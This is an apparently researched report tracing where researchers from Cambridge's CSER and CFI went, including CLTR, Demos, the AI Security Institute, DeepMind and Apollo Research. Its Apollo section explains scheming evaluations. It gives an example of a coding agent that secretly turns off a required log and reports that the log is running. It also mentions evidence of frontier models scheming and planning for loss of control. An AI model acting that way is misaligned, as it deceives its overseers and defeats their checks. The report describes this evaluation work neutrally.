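At least three researchers left the Cambridge centres for think tanks that work on AI: Jess Whittlestone, Elizabeth Seger and Matthijs Maas. Whittlestone and Maas are on CSER's alumni list, but Seger worked at CFI and CSER lists her as a research affiliate, so the count of 29 doesn't include her.

| Person | Post at the centres | First think-tank post | Since then |
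|---|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | Senior researcher at both centres; deputy director of AI:FAR | Head of AI Policy, CLTR, from March 2022 | Senior Adviser on AI Policy, CLTR (by November 2026) |
| Elizabeth Seger | Research assistant at CFI; led a CSER project in 2020 | Researcher, Centre for the Governance of AI | Director of Digital Policy, Demos; Senior Policy Advisor, Tony Blair Institute (by November 2025) |
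| Matthijs Maas | Research associate at CSER (there in 2021) | Senior Research Fellow and Head of AI Research, Legal Priorities Project | Senior Research Fellow at the same organisation, now the Institute for Law & AI |

Three moves in about ten years could be the known cases of a regular flow from Cambridge into policy work, or the three people may just have happened to know the right employers. Knowing how each person got the job, and whether the employer later hired anyone else from Cambridge, would help settle which.

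### How CLTR found its first head of AI policy

CLTR's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, came from government. Mercer, a lawyer by training, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development (DFID) and a speechwriter in its Secretary of State's office, according to CSER's *Angus Mercer*. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, including DFID, according to her CSER profile. They set up CLTR in 2020 to connect policymakers with academics who study long-term risks, and Dannreuther managed relations with the academics. Presumably the founders knew how to get recommendations to ministers and needed researchers to help write the recommendations.

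Both founders of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) were research affiliates at CSER by June 2021, though it isn't clear whether they became affiliates before or after they started CLTR. Neither had a job at CSER, so neither counts as former staff. Unlike CFI, CLTR did not grow out of CSER.

That month they and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published *Future Proof*, the report that Whittlestone and Belfield had helped to write. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) argued that tens of millions of pounds of government spending could make Britain much more resilient to extreme risks, above all biological threats and AI. Whittlestone wrote the AI section with Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

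The AI section recommended that the government spend £600,000 a year on tracking progress in AI, £1.5 million a year on a scheme to place technical experts in Parliament and the civil service, and £200,000 a year on testing the security of AI systems for as long as they are in use. It also recommended keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons and updating the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

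The recommendation on tracking progress was very close to Whittlestone's own view. Two months earlier, she had told CSER that AI developers knew much more than the governments trying to regulate them, and that it might be really important for governments to get better at monitoring AI. On 17 December 2021, six months after the report, CLTR announced that it had hired her. Her job was to lead the development of its AI recommendations, which she had already worked on as a co-author of the report, and to argue for them in senior policy circles.

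The interest between Whittlestone and CLTR seems to have been mutual. Whittlestone had said in the CSER interview that she liked being able to do concrete things and deal with people outside universities. In the announcement, CLTR quoted her as saying she was impressed by its record of turning academic expertise into policy.

She wasn't the only person who worked on *Future Proof* in 2021 and later joined CLTR's staff. Cassidy Nelson co-wrote the biosecurity section while she worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and sat on CLTR's board, and later became CLTR's head of biosecurity policy. *Future Proof* thanks James Ginns for his help, and he became head of risk management policy. According to CLTR's *Our Team*, Nelson, Ginns and Whittlestone headed its three policy areas in May 2024.

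This makes the report look like a route into CLTR for anyone who had worked on it, at Cambridge or elsewhere. CSER's website credits eleven authors in its entry for the report by Ord and colleagues, of whom five worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and only two at CSER. Cambridge contributed more in other ways. CSER produced three of the six items that the report recommended for further reading, and Martin Rees and Des Browne, who both had links to CSER, wrote endorsements.

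### What Whittlestone did at CLTR

When Whittlestone accepted the job, CLTR had two founders and planned to reach a team of six by the summer of 2022. By May 2024 it had eleven staff, including two AI policy managers alongside her.

According to TIME, in September 2023, shortly before the government's AI summit that autumn, she was spending much of her time advising British officials on the technical details behind AI policy. She wanted the summit to produce commitments that governments could hold companies to, rather than more voluntary promises like those the White House had secured in July. She had also worked with AI companies on safety policy and taken part in unofficial diplomacy with Chinese researchers.

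Although her audience had changed, she was still interested in the links between short-term and long-term AI policy, the subject of her 2019 grant. She co-wrote a paper arguing that the distinction between near-term and long-term risks was unhelpful, and in 2023 she encouraged officials to involve AI ethics experts in the summit. She also worried that extreme risks were by then drawing too much attention away from inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. This concern is slightly surprising from the head of AI policy at a think tank on extreme risks, but it fits her Cambridge research well.

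She has since given up the top AI job at CLTR but remains an adviser there. In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* listed her among its affiliates as a senior adviser on AI policy at CLTR, and named Hamish Hobbs as CLTR's director of AI policy. She was still head in May 2024, so the change came between those dates. Advisers often work part-time, so she may have a main job elsewhere, though there is no sign of one. If she does, she should be moved out of the think-tank row in the count of current posts.

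### Elizabeth Seger and epistemic security

Epistemic security means protecting a society's ability to reach informed decisions. For example, a country might have a safe vaccine for a dangerous new disease but be unable to act on what it knows because forged videos and automated accounts have left half the population unsure which doctors to believe. The subject interests people who study existential risk partly because a society in that state might also fail to deal with much worse dangers.

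Seger led CSER's project on epistemic security in 2020, according to her CSER profile. She was also writing a Cambridge doctorate on the similarities between users' trust in AI and lay people's trust in experts, and working as a research assistant at CFI. The project produced a report on threats to informed decision-making in democracies, which she wrote with Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others.

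In October 2019 Avin updated his CSER colleagues on epistemic security at a weekly meeting, according to a CSER record from a few months later. So she wasn't the only one who started CSER's work on the subject, and she may not have started it at all. Her thesis was already about how people decide whom to trust, though, so she had probably brought some of the relevant expertise with her.

From Cambridge she went to GovAI in Oxford. According to CSER, she studied how AI affects the way a society produces, spreads and absorbs information, extending the 2020 project. She wanted to identify particular threats, work out whether they made an existential catastrophe more likely, and find the best points at which to intervene. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Elizabeth Seger*, she worked at GovAI on open-source AI policy, which largely concerns whether developers should let anyone download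 their models. Both accounts are probably true, and each employer has emphasised the part closest to its own interests.

Seger then moved to Demos, a London think tank, as director of digital policy. She co-founded a network there to coordinate civil-society groups' responses to AI-related threats to information. This is presumably the Epistemic Security Network, whose 2025 launch Hannah Perry led, according to *Hannah Perry* (Tech Policy Press). Perry is now interim director of Demos's digital policy unit and has worked on building "crisis resilience for epistemic security". Seger had moved to the Tony Blair Institute by November 2025, so she stayed at Demos for at most about ten months after the launch.

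The network's name is the best evidence that Seger took the idea with her. Demos could have chosen a more familiar term for work on false information online, but it picked the one she had used at CSER. She may have had less influence on its concern with the problem, since a think tank with a digital policy unit would very likely have worked on AI and disinformation anyway. Others were also thinking along similar lines. Tommy Shaffer Shane assessed the "epistemic risks" of advanced AI for the UK's science and technology department before he joined CLTR, according to *Tommy Shaffer Shane*, a profile published by CNAS, an American security think tank.

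Seger's work has since broadened. She is now a senior policy advisor at the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, where she covers democratic resilience, cyber-security and open-source policy. She also leads its work on global AI governance, according to the OECD's *Elizabeth Seger*, and in May 2026 she co-wrote an article on collective AI security for the OECD's website. She still names epistemic security among her favourite lines of research and remains an affiliate of AI:FAR. But the network stayed at Demos when she left, much as Avin had stayed at CSER when she went to Oxford. She therefore seems to have brought the agenda to new organisations while it continued at the old ones.

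### Matthijs Maas and a different kind of think tank

Maas's British policy work at CSER made a move to a London think tank plausible. He led a submission to the government on its National Resilience Strategy. In 2021 he and four colleagues, including Whittlestone and Avin, also wrote evidence for a House of Lords committee on risk planning.

His main research was international, though. As part of AI:FAR, he studied how global rules could adapt to extreme technological risks, how military AI might contribute to a catastrophe, and how AI would affect international law. He also studied past cases in which countries had held back from a technology, alone or by agreement.

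Matthijs Maas went on to the Legal Priorities Project as a senior research fellow and head of AI research. According to his CSER page, he worked there on mapping "theories of change" for long-term AI governance. A theory of change is an account of the steps by which an action is supposed to lead to a result. For instance, someone who wants governments to license AI developers should be able to explain who would pass the law, who would enforce it and why developers wouldn't move abroad.

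The organisation is now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), and Maas is still a senior research fellow there. LawAI's page on him lists his subjects as international institutions for governing AI, the effect of AI on international law, and laws that can adapt to new technology. These are close to what he studied in Cambridge. Oxford University Press published his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* in 2025, and that December he published research on "treaty-following AI", meaning AI systems that would comply with a treaty.

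Maas's job hardly belongs in the same category as Whittlestone's. CLTR hired her to persuade British officials, while he mainly writes legal research for an international readership. His move could reasonably count as academic, since a researcher in a law faculty might have written the same book. He also remains an associate fellow of CFI. Of the three, his work seems to have changed the least.

### Pipeline or acquaintances

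Besides Whittlestone, the only person on CSER's alumni list with a known think-tank job is Natalie Jones, who works on fossil fuels at an international institute. Whittlestone is therefore the only one of CSER's 29 alumni known to work at a British policy think tank. Including former CFI staff adds Seger.

CSER is so small that few of its alumni would join think tanks in any year, even if think tanks were a common destination. Its 29 alumni left over a little more than nine years, or about three a year. If a fifth of them had gone to British think tanks, that would be about six people, or one roughly every 19 months. So many alumni are untraced that the numbers alone are not enough to rule this out.

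CLTR is the one think tank with close ties to CSER, but of its eleven staff in May 2024, only Whittlestone was on CSER's alumni list. Shaffer Shane came from the science and technology department, where he had led a £10 million programme to develop AI techniques for analysing disinformation. Hobbs, who has taken over leading CLTR's AI work, had been a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had advised both the Australian prime minister and the UK government's Office for AI, according to the OECD. This suggests that CLTR doesn't rely on the Cambridge centres for staff, though it is only one employer with a handful of vacancies, and perhaps nobody from Cambridge applied.

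GovAI takes on fellows partly in order to send them to other organisations, whereas CSER and CFI hired people mainly to do research in Cambridge. GovAI employs a director of talent and several hiring specialists, and in 2025 it had 74 people on its full-time, three-month fellowships, more than twice the number of names on CSER's alumni list. Its annual report lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places that alumni of its programmes went that year. However, a three-month fellowship is much shorter than a postdoc, and some of the fellows would surely have got such jobs without it.

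There is better evidence for acquaintance, at least in Whittlestone's case. *Future Proof* had contributors from Oxford and Cambridge who had been meeting for some time. Ord visited CSER in November 2019, and Belfield presented CSER's work at the Future of Humanity Institute the next month. The effective altruism movement provided another connection. CLTR's first two recruits from outside its founding team, Whittlestone and Gabriella Overödder, were hired at the same time and had both worked for 80,000 Hours, a small careers charity. Whittlestone had helped to develop the charity, while Overödder had done contract work for it and had also run Effective Altruism Sweden.

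Seger's and Maas's moves are harder to explain, because there is no public account of how either got the job. GovAI does have many links with the people mentioned here. Leung helped found it, Anderljung is its principal researcher, and Whittlestone, Seger and LawAI's director of research, Cullen O'Keefe, are affiliates. Ó hÉigeartaigh sits on GovAI's board, though he may not have been on it when GovAI hired Seger.

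In 2024 CLTR's board included someone from the Tony Blair Institute, where Seger now works, but that person worked on Sahel geopolitics and probably had nothing to do with Seger's appointment. The field is so small that almost any two people in it have a colleague in common.

Hiring an acquaintance can also be sensible, since a bad appointment does a lot of harm in a think tank with two staff. But such moves depend on particular people, so a centre that wants to place its researchers will find them hard to repeat. It could encourage more of them by having its postdocs write reports with think tanks, which wouldn't cost much. This might not always work, as *Future Proof* had two authors from CSER's staff and only one of them went to CLTR.

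## Moves to government AI bodies

Very few people from the Cambridge centres seem to have gone to work on AI inside a government. The best-documented case is Shahar Avin of CSER, who went on loan and kept his Cambridge job. Jess Whittlestone, Elizabeth Seger and Matthijs Maas joined organisations that advise governments from outside.

### What AISI is and whom it hires

Avin went to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI tests leading AI systems before and after companies release them, briefs British and allied policymakers on the risks, and pays for outside research. It says its funding is £66 million a year. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

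When the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department employed only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to take the job. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of such experience combined. They had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. The taskforce wanted more people like them, especially AI researchers interested in technical risk assessments.

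Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 new technical researchers and hoped for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. The Star, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reported roughly 100 employees in total, from intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies. The last two figures don't quite agree, since AISI also employs policy and operations staff, but by either figure AISI is several times the size of CSER.

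AISI still recruits mainly technical people. Two of its adverts with deadlines in the summer of 2026, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* and *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, were for jobs in model transparency and security. Some senior staff are exceptions. Christopher Summerfield, who joined to lead research on AI's effects on society, is a cognitive neuroscientist from Oxford, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

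### Shahar Avin's secondment

On 22 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, UK technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in research grants. According to the government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, Avin and Summerfield would lead the programme from inside AISI. Avin would join on secondment, a temporary posting with a right to return.

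The grants were for systemic AI safety, which means protecting the institutions and infrastructure into which companies release AI, rather than making the AI itself safer. For cyberattacks, AISI's usual tests measure how much a model can help an attacker. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explains that systemic work would examine how vulnerable a country's critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to make it less so, perhaps by using AI to defend it. Similarly, someone worried about fake images could work on the platforms that spread them rather than on the image generators.

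Avin was an unusually good fit for this job. The government introduced him as a senior researcher at CSER who had previously worked at Google, and didn't mention his thesis on research funding, which was just as relevant to a grant programme. He knew about research funding before he joined CSER, but he did much of his work on AI risk there, so his move is one of the better cases so far for saying that the centre supplied expertise a new employer needed.

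Avin and Leung also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 21-author paper on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both joined the taskforce's advisory board, and Divya Siddarth, who went to the taskforce on secondment. AISI announced Leung's appointment two days before the government announced Avin's. The author list doesn't show who worked closely together, and there is no public account of how AISI chose Avin, but some people there almost certainly knew him already.

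It is unclear when he went back. CSER announced the secondment without giving its length, and neither the government nor the university seems to have announced its end. CSER still listed him as full-time staff in January 2025, a few weeks before the first grants were due to start, but universities normally keep seconded staff on their lists, so he could have been working at AISI at the time. He had most likely returned by May 2026, when the Institute for Technology and Humanity listed him as an assistant research professor. That listing isn't conclusive either, but the title was new and the first grants had probably ended by then.

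### What the grants paid for

AISI opened the first round of grants in October 2024. The UK government set aside £4 million for about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each, and promised the rest of the £8.5 million in later phases, according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The grants were for 12 months of exploratory work, which AISI expected to begin on 5 February 2025, according to its *Systemic Safety Grants*.

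There were more than 300 applications. Over 150 external reviewers cut them to 82, and a panel of experts assessed those. AISI made the final choice and announced 20 awards in April 2025, so fewer than 7% of applicants succeeded. Avin had written about funding science by lottery, but this was an ordinary competition. It is hard to say how far the final list reflects his judgement, because two national research funders ran the assessment and AISI's announcement of the results, *Strengthening AI resilience*, doesn't mention him.

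At Oxford, Adel Bibi and two colleagues are studying AI agents that can send emails or make bank transactions for their users. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, they want to find ways to test these agents and eventually certify them as safe. The Alan Turing Institute, which the government had earlier named as a partner in the programme, won a grant to study how AI-made disinformation could lead to public disorder after a security incident. A Nottingham project is about how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, and a joint project between Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin University covers the safe use of AI in the public sector.

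If every project received the maximum, the round cost £4 million, or about $5 million. The public grants to CSER listed earlier total about $5.8 million over more than a decade, so a programme that a CSER researcher helped to lead may have given out nearly as much in one round. Although the money was the government's, and Summerfield or somebody else could presumably have run the programme without Avin, a junior academic seldom gets that much influence over a field by writing papers.

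*Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) said that AISI would invite bids for more substantial projects after the first round. No title in AISI's dated list of blog posts refers to a second round up to late October 2026. As far as the public record shows, the programme had funded 20 projects by then and committed less than half of its £8.5 million.

AISI may have moved the remainder into other schemes. AISI's *We are now the AI Security Institute* describes its Challenge Fund, which also offered up to £200,000 per project and was partly meant to prevent AI failures from disrupting finance, healthcare and energy. By February 2026, a separate programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had made 60 awards. AISI put total support for it at £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. Systemic safety looks like a fairly small part of AISI's funding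 by comparison.

### What a secondment changes

When a researcher joins a government department on secondment instead of resigning, the university gets them back, along with whatever they learned. Avin would have learned how a department designs a grant competition, and perhaps what hundreds of British research teams thought was worth studying. AISI had also planned to meet grantees regularly, so he may have come back knowing many of them.

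The government's gain is more temporary. Once the researcher leaves, it still has the programme and its records, but it has to contact Cambridge with any questions about why the programme was designed as it was. But secondments let governments borrow people who wouldn't give up an academic career for a civil service job. The taskforce made several such arrangements in 2023. Yarin Gal became its research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and both founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on how the public can steer technology, came on secondment.

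A secondment also lets a researcher on a grant-funded contract gain experience of government without leaving the university. It can be awkward for the centre, which may have promised a funder work that the absent researcher was supposed to do. Who paid Avin's salary while he was away isn't public, so it is impossible to say whether CSER saved or lost money.

Avin did not leave CSER, so he is not counted among its former staff. The tally of CSER alumni in government remains at zero.

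### David Krueger and the Frontier AI Taskforce

David Krueger, who was an assistant professor at Cambridge and a CSER affiliate, held a research post in the taskforce. In September 2023 the taskforce said only that he would be "working with" it while it planned its research. By 1 November he was calling himself a research director there, in a question-and-answer piece from the University of Cambridge (2023). He has since moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, describes him in its profile *David Krueger* as a former research director at the AI Security Institute. This is probably the same job under the organisation's current name, although he may have stayed on after the taskforce became an institute.

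Krueger's appointment is weak evidence of what CSER taught people. He was an affiliate, and affiliates may spend very little time on a centre's work. CSER's *David Krueger* describes him as a machine-learning academic. When the taskforce introduced him, it mentioned his Cambridge laboratory and his research group on deep learning and alignment, but not CSER. The taskforce was trying to recruit people with that technical background, and he didn't get it from CSER, which had few machine-learning researchers of its own. If anything, CSER gained expertise by having him as an affiliate.

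The link did bring Krueger into contact with the centre's staff. He co-wrote a paper on trustworthy AI development with Avin and Haydn Belfield, and another with Rajkumar, the department's only specialist in 2023, and John Burden, who has worked at both centres. Such contacts may have helped people in Cambridge hear about the taskforce early. But the second paper had 22 authors, and Krueger's own expertise is a simpler explanation for his appointment.

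### Why there are so few others

No former employee of either centre is known to work at AISI, in the technology department or at the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most capable AI models. The closest case is Charlotte Stix, who returned to AI policy at the European Commission after CFI. Alex Marcoci held a fellowship in the technology department and Clarissa Rios Rojas worked at the United Nations, but both roles were mainly about subjects other than AI.

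Other former staff may well have moved to government AI bodies, since many have present jobs that are unknown. AISI names its leaders on its website but describes everyone else only by the kinds of places they came from, so a former CSER research assistant in a junior policy job there could easily go unnoticed.

Still, there are good reasons to expect a low number, most obviously that AISI mostly wants people who can build and run tests on AI models. In October 2026 its blog covered safeguards for protein models, coding agents that recreate biological software, and the security of its own test systems. CSER's alumni include a lawyer, a molecular biologist and several people who worked on climate or biological risks, and few of them could do that work without retraining.

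This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI also studies how AI influences people and how society can become more resilient to it, which would suit a philosopher or social scientist from CFI quite well. AISI also has policy and strategy teams, but it says their members have experience in the prime minister's office, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. Someone with three years as a postdoc would compete with experienced officials for those jobs.

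AISI also opened only 14 months before the date of CSER's alumni list, in November 2023. At the average rate of about three departures a year, only three or four of the 29 people would have left in that time. Even if each of them had a one-in-five chance of going to AISI, which would make it a very popular destination, the chance that none went there would still be between 41% and 51%. People who left earlier could have joined AISI as a second or third job, but they would have had to give up what they were doing.

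The EU AI Office is newer still, and the Commission generally hires citizens of EU countries, which excludes many British researchers.

Some researchers may also have seen little need to move. While working at CSER, Haydn Belfield advised the British, American and Singaporean governments, as well as the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, according to the University of Oxford's page on him. This was not a government post, but a civil service job has less to offer someone who can already get a hearing from officials while still choosing their own research.

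## Moves to AI companies and independent evaluators

AI companies make many decisions before officials or academics hear about them, so a researcher who wants to affect those decisions has a reason to work for one. Three people linked to CFI have taken jobs at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, and Haydn Belfield has probably joined them. Charlotte Stix, who also worked at CFI, is at Apollo Research, which tests other companies' models.

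DeepMind builds frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, and decides what to train and when to release it. Apollo, an evaluator, can show that a model is dangerous, but then has to persuade the developer or a government to act. Epoch AI, whose director Jaime Sevilla is a CSER affiliate, mostly tracks trends across the industry.

| Person | Link to the centres | Employer | Main work | Builds models? |
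|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Shevlin | CFI researcher since 2017, still there part-time | Google DeepMind | Machine consciousness, human-AI relationships | No sign of it |
| Haydn Belfield | Staff at CSER, later at CFI | Google DeepMind (unconfirmed) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Matthew McGill, formerly Crosby | CFI research fellow based at Imperial | Google DeepMind | AI agents | Yes |
| Ryan Burnell | Former Cambridge researcher, CFI associate fellow | Google DeepMind | Cognitive tests and human data for Gemini | Helps to |
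| Charlotte Stix | Former CFI research associate | Apollo Research | Governance | No sign of it |
| Jaime Sevilla | CSER affiliate | Epoch AI | Trends and forecasts | No sign of it |

None of the six is known to work mainly on technical alignment research. The two who work directly on models both came from a CFI programme that compares human, animal and artificial minds.

### Henry Shevlin's two jobs

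DeepMind appointed Shevlin to the new post of "Philosopher" in May 2026. According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, his subjects are machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. He still teaches and does research part-time at CFI.

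According to his CV, Shevlin is still a senior researcher and associate director for education at Cambridge, but he stopped directing the Kinds of Intelligence programme in June 2026, a month after starting at DeepMind. He hasn't left CFI, so he doesn't count as former staff.

His academic work suggests what a company might want from him. He has written about how we could know when a robot was a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake, and, with Marta Halina, about the need for care in applying rich psychological terms to AI. More recently he has written about the ethics of social AI, which covers systems that people treat as friends or partners. A company has to settle practical versions of these questions, such as whether a chatbot may tell a lonely user that it missed them.

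DeepMind seems to have hired Shevlin for a specialism he developed at CFI. His doctorate was on consciousness, perception and short-term memory, and his listed publications on AI begin in 2019, two years after he arrived in Cambridge.

### How firm the evidence is for Haydn Belfield

Belfield's scholarly profile lists Google DeepMind, but no first-hand announcement or paper seems to confirm the job, its title or its starting date. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (January 2026) still describes him as a research fellow at CFI. In May, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's list of people did not include him. That would fit a departure in early 2026, although the list also omitted Alex Marcoci, which suggests that it has gaps. The University of Oxford's page about his doctorate doesn't help, because it still lists him at CSER.

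So he has probably moved, but I include him among the departures to AI companies only provisionally. I'd guess he works on policy or governance, because nearly everything he has published on AI is about its security implications or how to govern it. His thesis is about what arms control for nuclear, biological and cyber weapons can teach people who want international rules for AI. He also had contacts at the company. The contributors' biographies for the January paper include both him and Don Wallace, who works on policy and strategy at DeepMind.

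### From animal tests to AI agents

Matthew Crosby, who now goes by Matthew McGill, went to DeepMind. CFI's *Matthew McGill* describes him as a senior research scientist who works on building intelligent agents. As Crosby, he was a research fellow in the Kinds of Intelligence programme, based in Murray Shanahan's laboratory at Imperial College London. He is a borderline case as a former staff member because CFI gave him a title but the University of Cambridge lists him as an Imperial postdoc.

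At CFI he worked on Animal-AI, a set of tests informed by research on animal intelligence. CFI contrasts it with typical AI tests, which take their questions from the same source as the training data, so a system can do well by picking up patterns peculiar to that source. Animal-AI's designers wanted to know whether a system could handle problems unlike those it had trained on, as many animals can. For instance, an animal that has watched food disappear behind a wall may look for it there even if it has never seen that wall before. The project held its first competition in 2019.

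The credits for Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* list a "Matt McGill", presumably the same person, among the core contributors. Genie 4 generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it. DeepMind hopes AI agents will learn new skills in such worlds, and is also trying the worlds out for robotics. McGill has therefore gone from designing simulated tests of what AI can't do to helping make AI more capable, so his post isn't AI-relevant by the rule used to count CSER's alumni. A donor who worries about how fast AI is advancing might even count his move as a loss.

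Ryan Burnell's job is closer to his earlier work. According to his page, *Dr Ryan Burnell*, he works on DeepMind's Gemini team, using ideas from cognitive science to help build more capable, robust and safe systems. The page also lists earlier research posts at Cambridge, Imperial and the Alan Turing Institute. The Cambridge post was probably at CFI, because CFI's *Kinds of intelligence* lists him as an associate fellow.

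*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, March 2026) presents a way to compare AI with people across ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system tasks for each ability, keeping the test questions out of its training data. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults and work out where the system falls in the range of human scores. A system might do better than 90% of adults on memory but worse than 70% of them on planning, and a single overall score would hide that difference.

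DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities that existing tests cover worst, including attention and learning. This is evaluation work, so Burnell's job counts as AI-relevant. But developers can use the same tests to find where a model is unsafe and where to improve it next, and his page lists both safety and capability as aims.

Shevlin, McGill and Burnell all have links to CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme. Shanahan, who led CFI's partner group at Imperial, was a senior research scientist at DeepMind while also a professor. The known moves from the Cambridge centres to DeepMind therefore came mainly through one CFI programme, and CSER's work on catastrophic risk contributed Belfield at most. A company that wants to build and measure intelligence has an obvious reason to hire from a group that studies what intelligence is.

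### Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research

Stix's current job at Apollo is a fairly natural continuation of her work at CFI. According to CSaP, her project there was about how technologists and policymakers could work together, and how companies could balance commercial duties against longer-term challenges. She then coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI. Her route from there to Apollo is less clear. She completed a doctorate at some point, since her profile from her time at CFI lists a master's degree and Apollo now calls her Dr Stix. The World Economic Forum's *Charlotte S* lists her as Apollo's head of AI governance, while Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists her as chief governance officer, which looks like a promotion.

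Apollo has worked since 2023 on what it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers or users didn't intend. For example, a coding agent told to finish a job quickly and log every change would be scheming in a small way if it switched off the log to save time and then reported that the log was running. An evaluator can test for this by setting up a simulated workplace in which deception would help the model reach a goal, then checking whether the model deceives anyone.

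In 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release and published what it describes as the first evidence that frontier models can scheme. It says it ran evaluations for all the major AI developers in 2025, presumably including DeepMind. It also worked with OpenAI on ways to train models not to scheme. Apollo therefore does technical alignment research, but Stix leads its governance work.

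Her team's work starts from the problem that a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and rules that apply on release don't cover that use. Apollo's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines how to govern this internal deployment. Apollo has also produced a playbook to help governments prepare for a loss of control over an advanced AI system.

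### Jaime Sevilla was never on CSER's staff

CSER describes Jaime Sevilla as a research affiliate. His CV dates the affiliation from 2019 and lists no paid post at the centre, so CSER appears never to have employed him.

Epoch AI also started outside Cambridge. In the TIME profile *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, Henshall (2024) traces it to Sevilla's doctorate at Aberdeen, where he noticed during the COVID-19 lockdowns that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had heard him speak at their old school, spent their spare time going through hundreds of papers to record how much computing power and data each important model had used. Sevilla then paused his doctorate and recruited volunteers, and Epoch became an organisation in April 2022. Two years later, it had 13 employees.

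Epoch's records have been useful to governments. Both the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI set stricter rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and officials need data to decide where to set such a threshold. Lennart Heim told Henshall that Epoch's database had been invaluable for this, but he was an early member of Epoch and so isn't a neutral judge. According to CSER, Heim also wrote a report on computing power and AI governance with Belfield, Shahar Avin and others. CSER's staff therefore worked with people from Epoch, but this doesn't mean CSER trained Epoch's director.

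### What insiders can influence

People who favour working inside AI companies argue that insiders can shape decisions that outsiders never see. DeepMind's governance team is a good example. In *Select Recorded Talks*, Allan Dafoe, another CSER affiliate, described his job there in 2024 as overseeing policy, risk assessment, protective measures and tests for dangerous capabilities. CSER's *Allan Dafoe* lists earlier academic posts at Oxford and Yale. A Google DeepMind job advert says the team helps to build the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it manages the risks of its most advanced models. Someone who helps to write the framework can argue about which dangers to test for before the company decides, while an academic can criticise it once it has been published.

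Shevlin could also raise concerns about a product before its launch, when it would be easier to change. He might, for example, think that a planned voice assistant would encourage lonely people to believe it loved them. At Cambridge, he would probably learn about the product at the same time as everyone else.

But access to a decision doesn't guarantee influence over it. Public descriptions of Shevlin's role list the subjects it covers but don't indicate that he can delay a product. Companies also have the most reason to listen to staff who are hard to replace, so the engineers who train a company's models have more bargaining power than a philosopher or a policy researcher. If his colleagues ignored his warning about the assistant, he might not be free to repeat it in public.

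In 2025, 60 MPs signed a letter criticising DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro because they feared that the company had broken its international promises on AI safety, as Varsity recalls in its article on Shevlin. Dafoe was already overseeing frontier safety at DeepMind in 2024, so having a frontier safety team didn't spare the company that criticism. This is only weak evidence against joining an AI company, since the team may have prevented worse decisions that nobody heard about. But someone who achieved nothing could make the same defence, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

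### Whittlestone's reason for staying outside

Jess Whittlestone, by contrast, was head of AI policy at CLTR in 2023, when TIME reported her concern that many people in AI safety and governance work in industry, which makes them vulnerable to conflicts of interest. She hoped to take extreme risks seriously while being free of such conflicts. Her comments don't show that she ever turned down a company job.

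A conflict of interest exists when someone has a reason to favour one answer, whether or not it changes their judgement. As an example of a claim that independent people ought to check, Whittlestone cited AI companies' repeated promise that large benefits for society are "just around the corner" if others let them push ahead. She said she was "somewhat skeptical". Even without orders from the company, an employee would find it awkward to express that doubt to a journalist. After a few years among colleagues who believe in the benefits, and perhaps with shares in the company, the employee might also find it harder to doubt the promise.

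She had worked with prominent companies on safety policy but did not want to depend on them. At a think tank, she could advise both companies and the officials who might regulate them.

A second objection is that when companies hire experts, they leave fewer for everyone else. Few people have spent years studying machine consciousness, so if a company hires one, a parliamentary committee that wants independent advice has noticeably fewer people to ask. A good job at DeepMind might persuade more students to take up the subject, but getting from a first degree to Shevlin's level of experience takes most of a decade.

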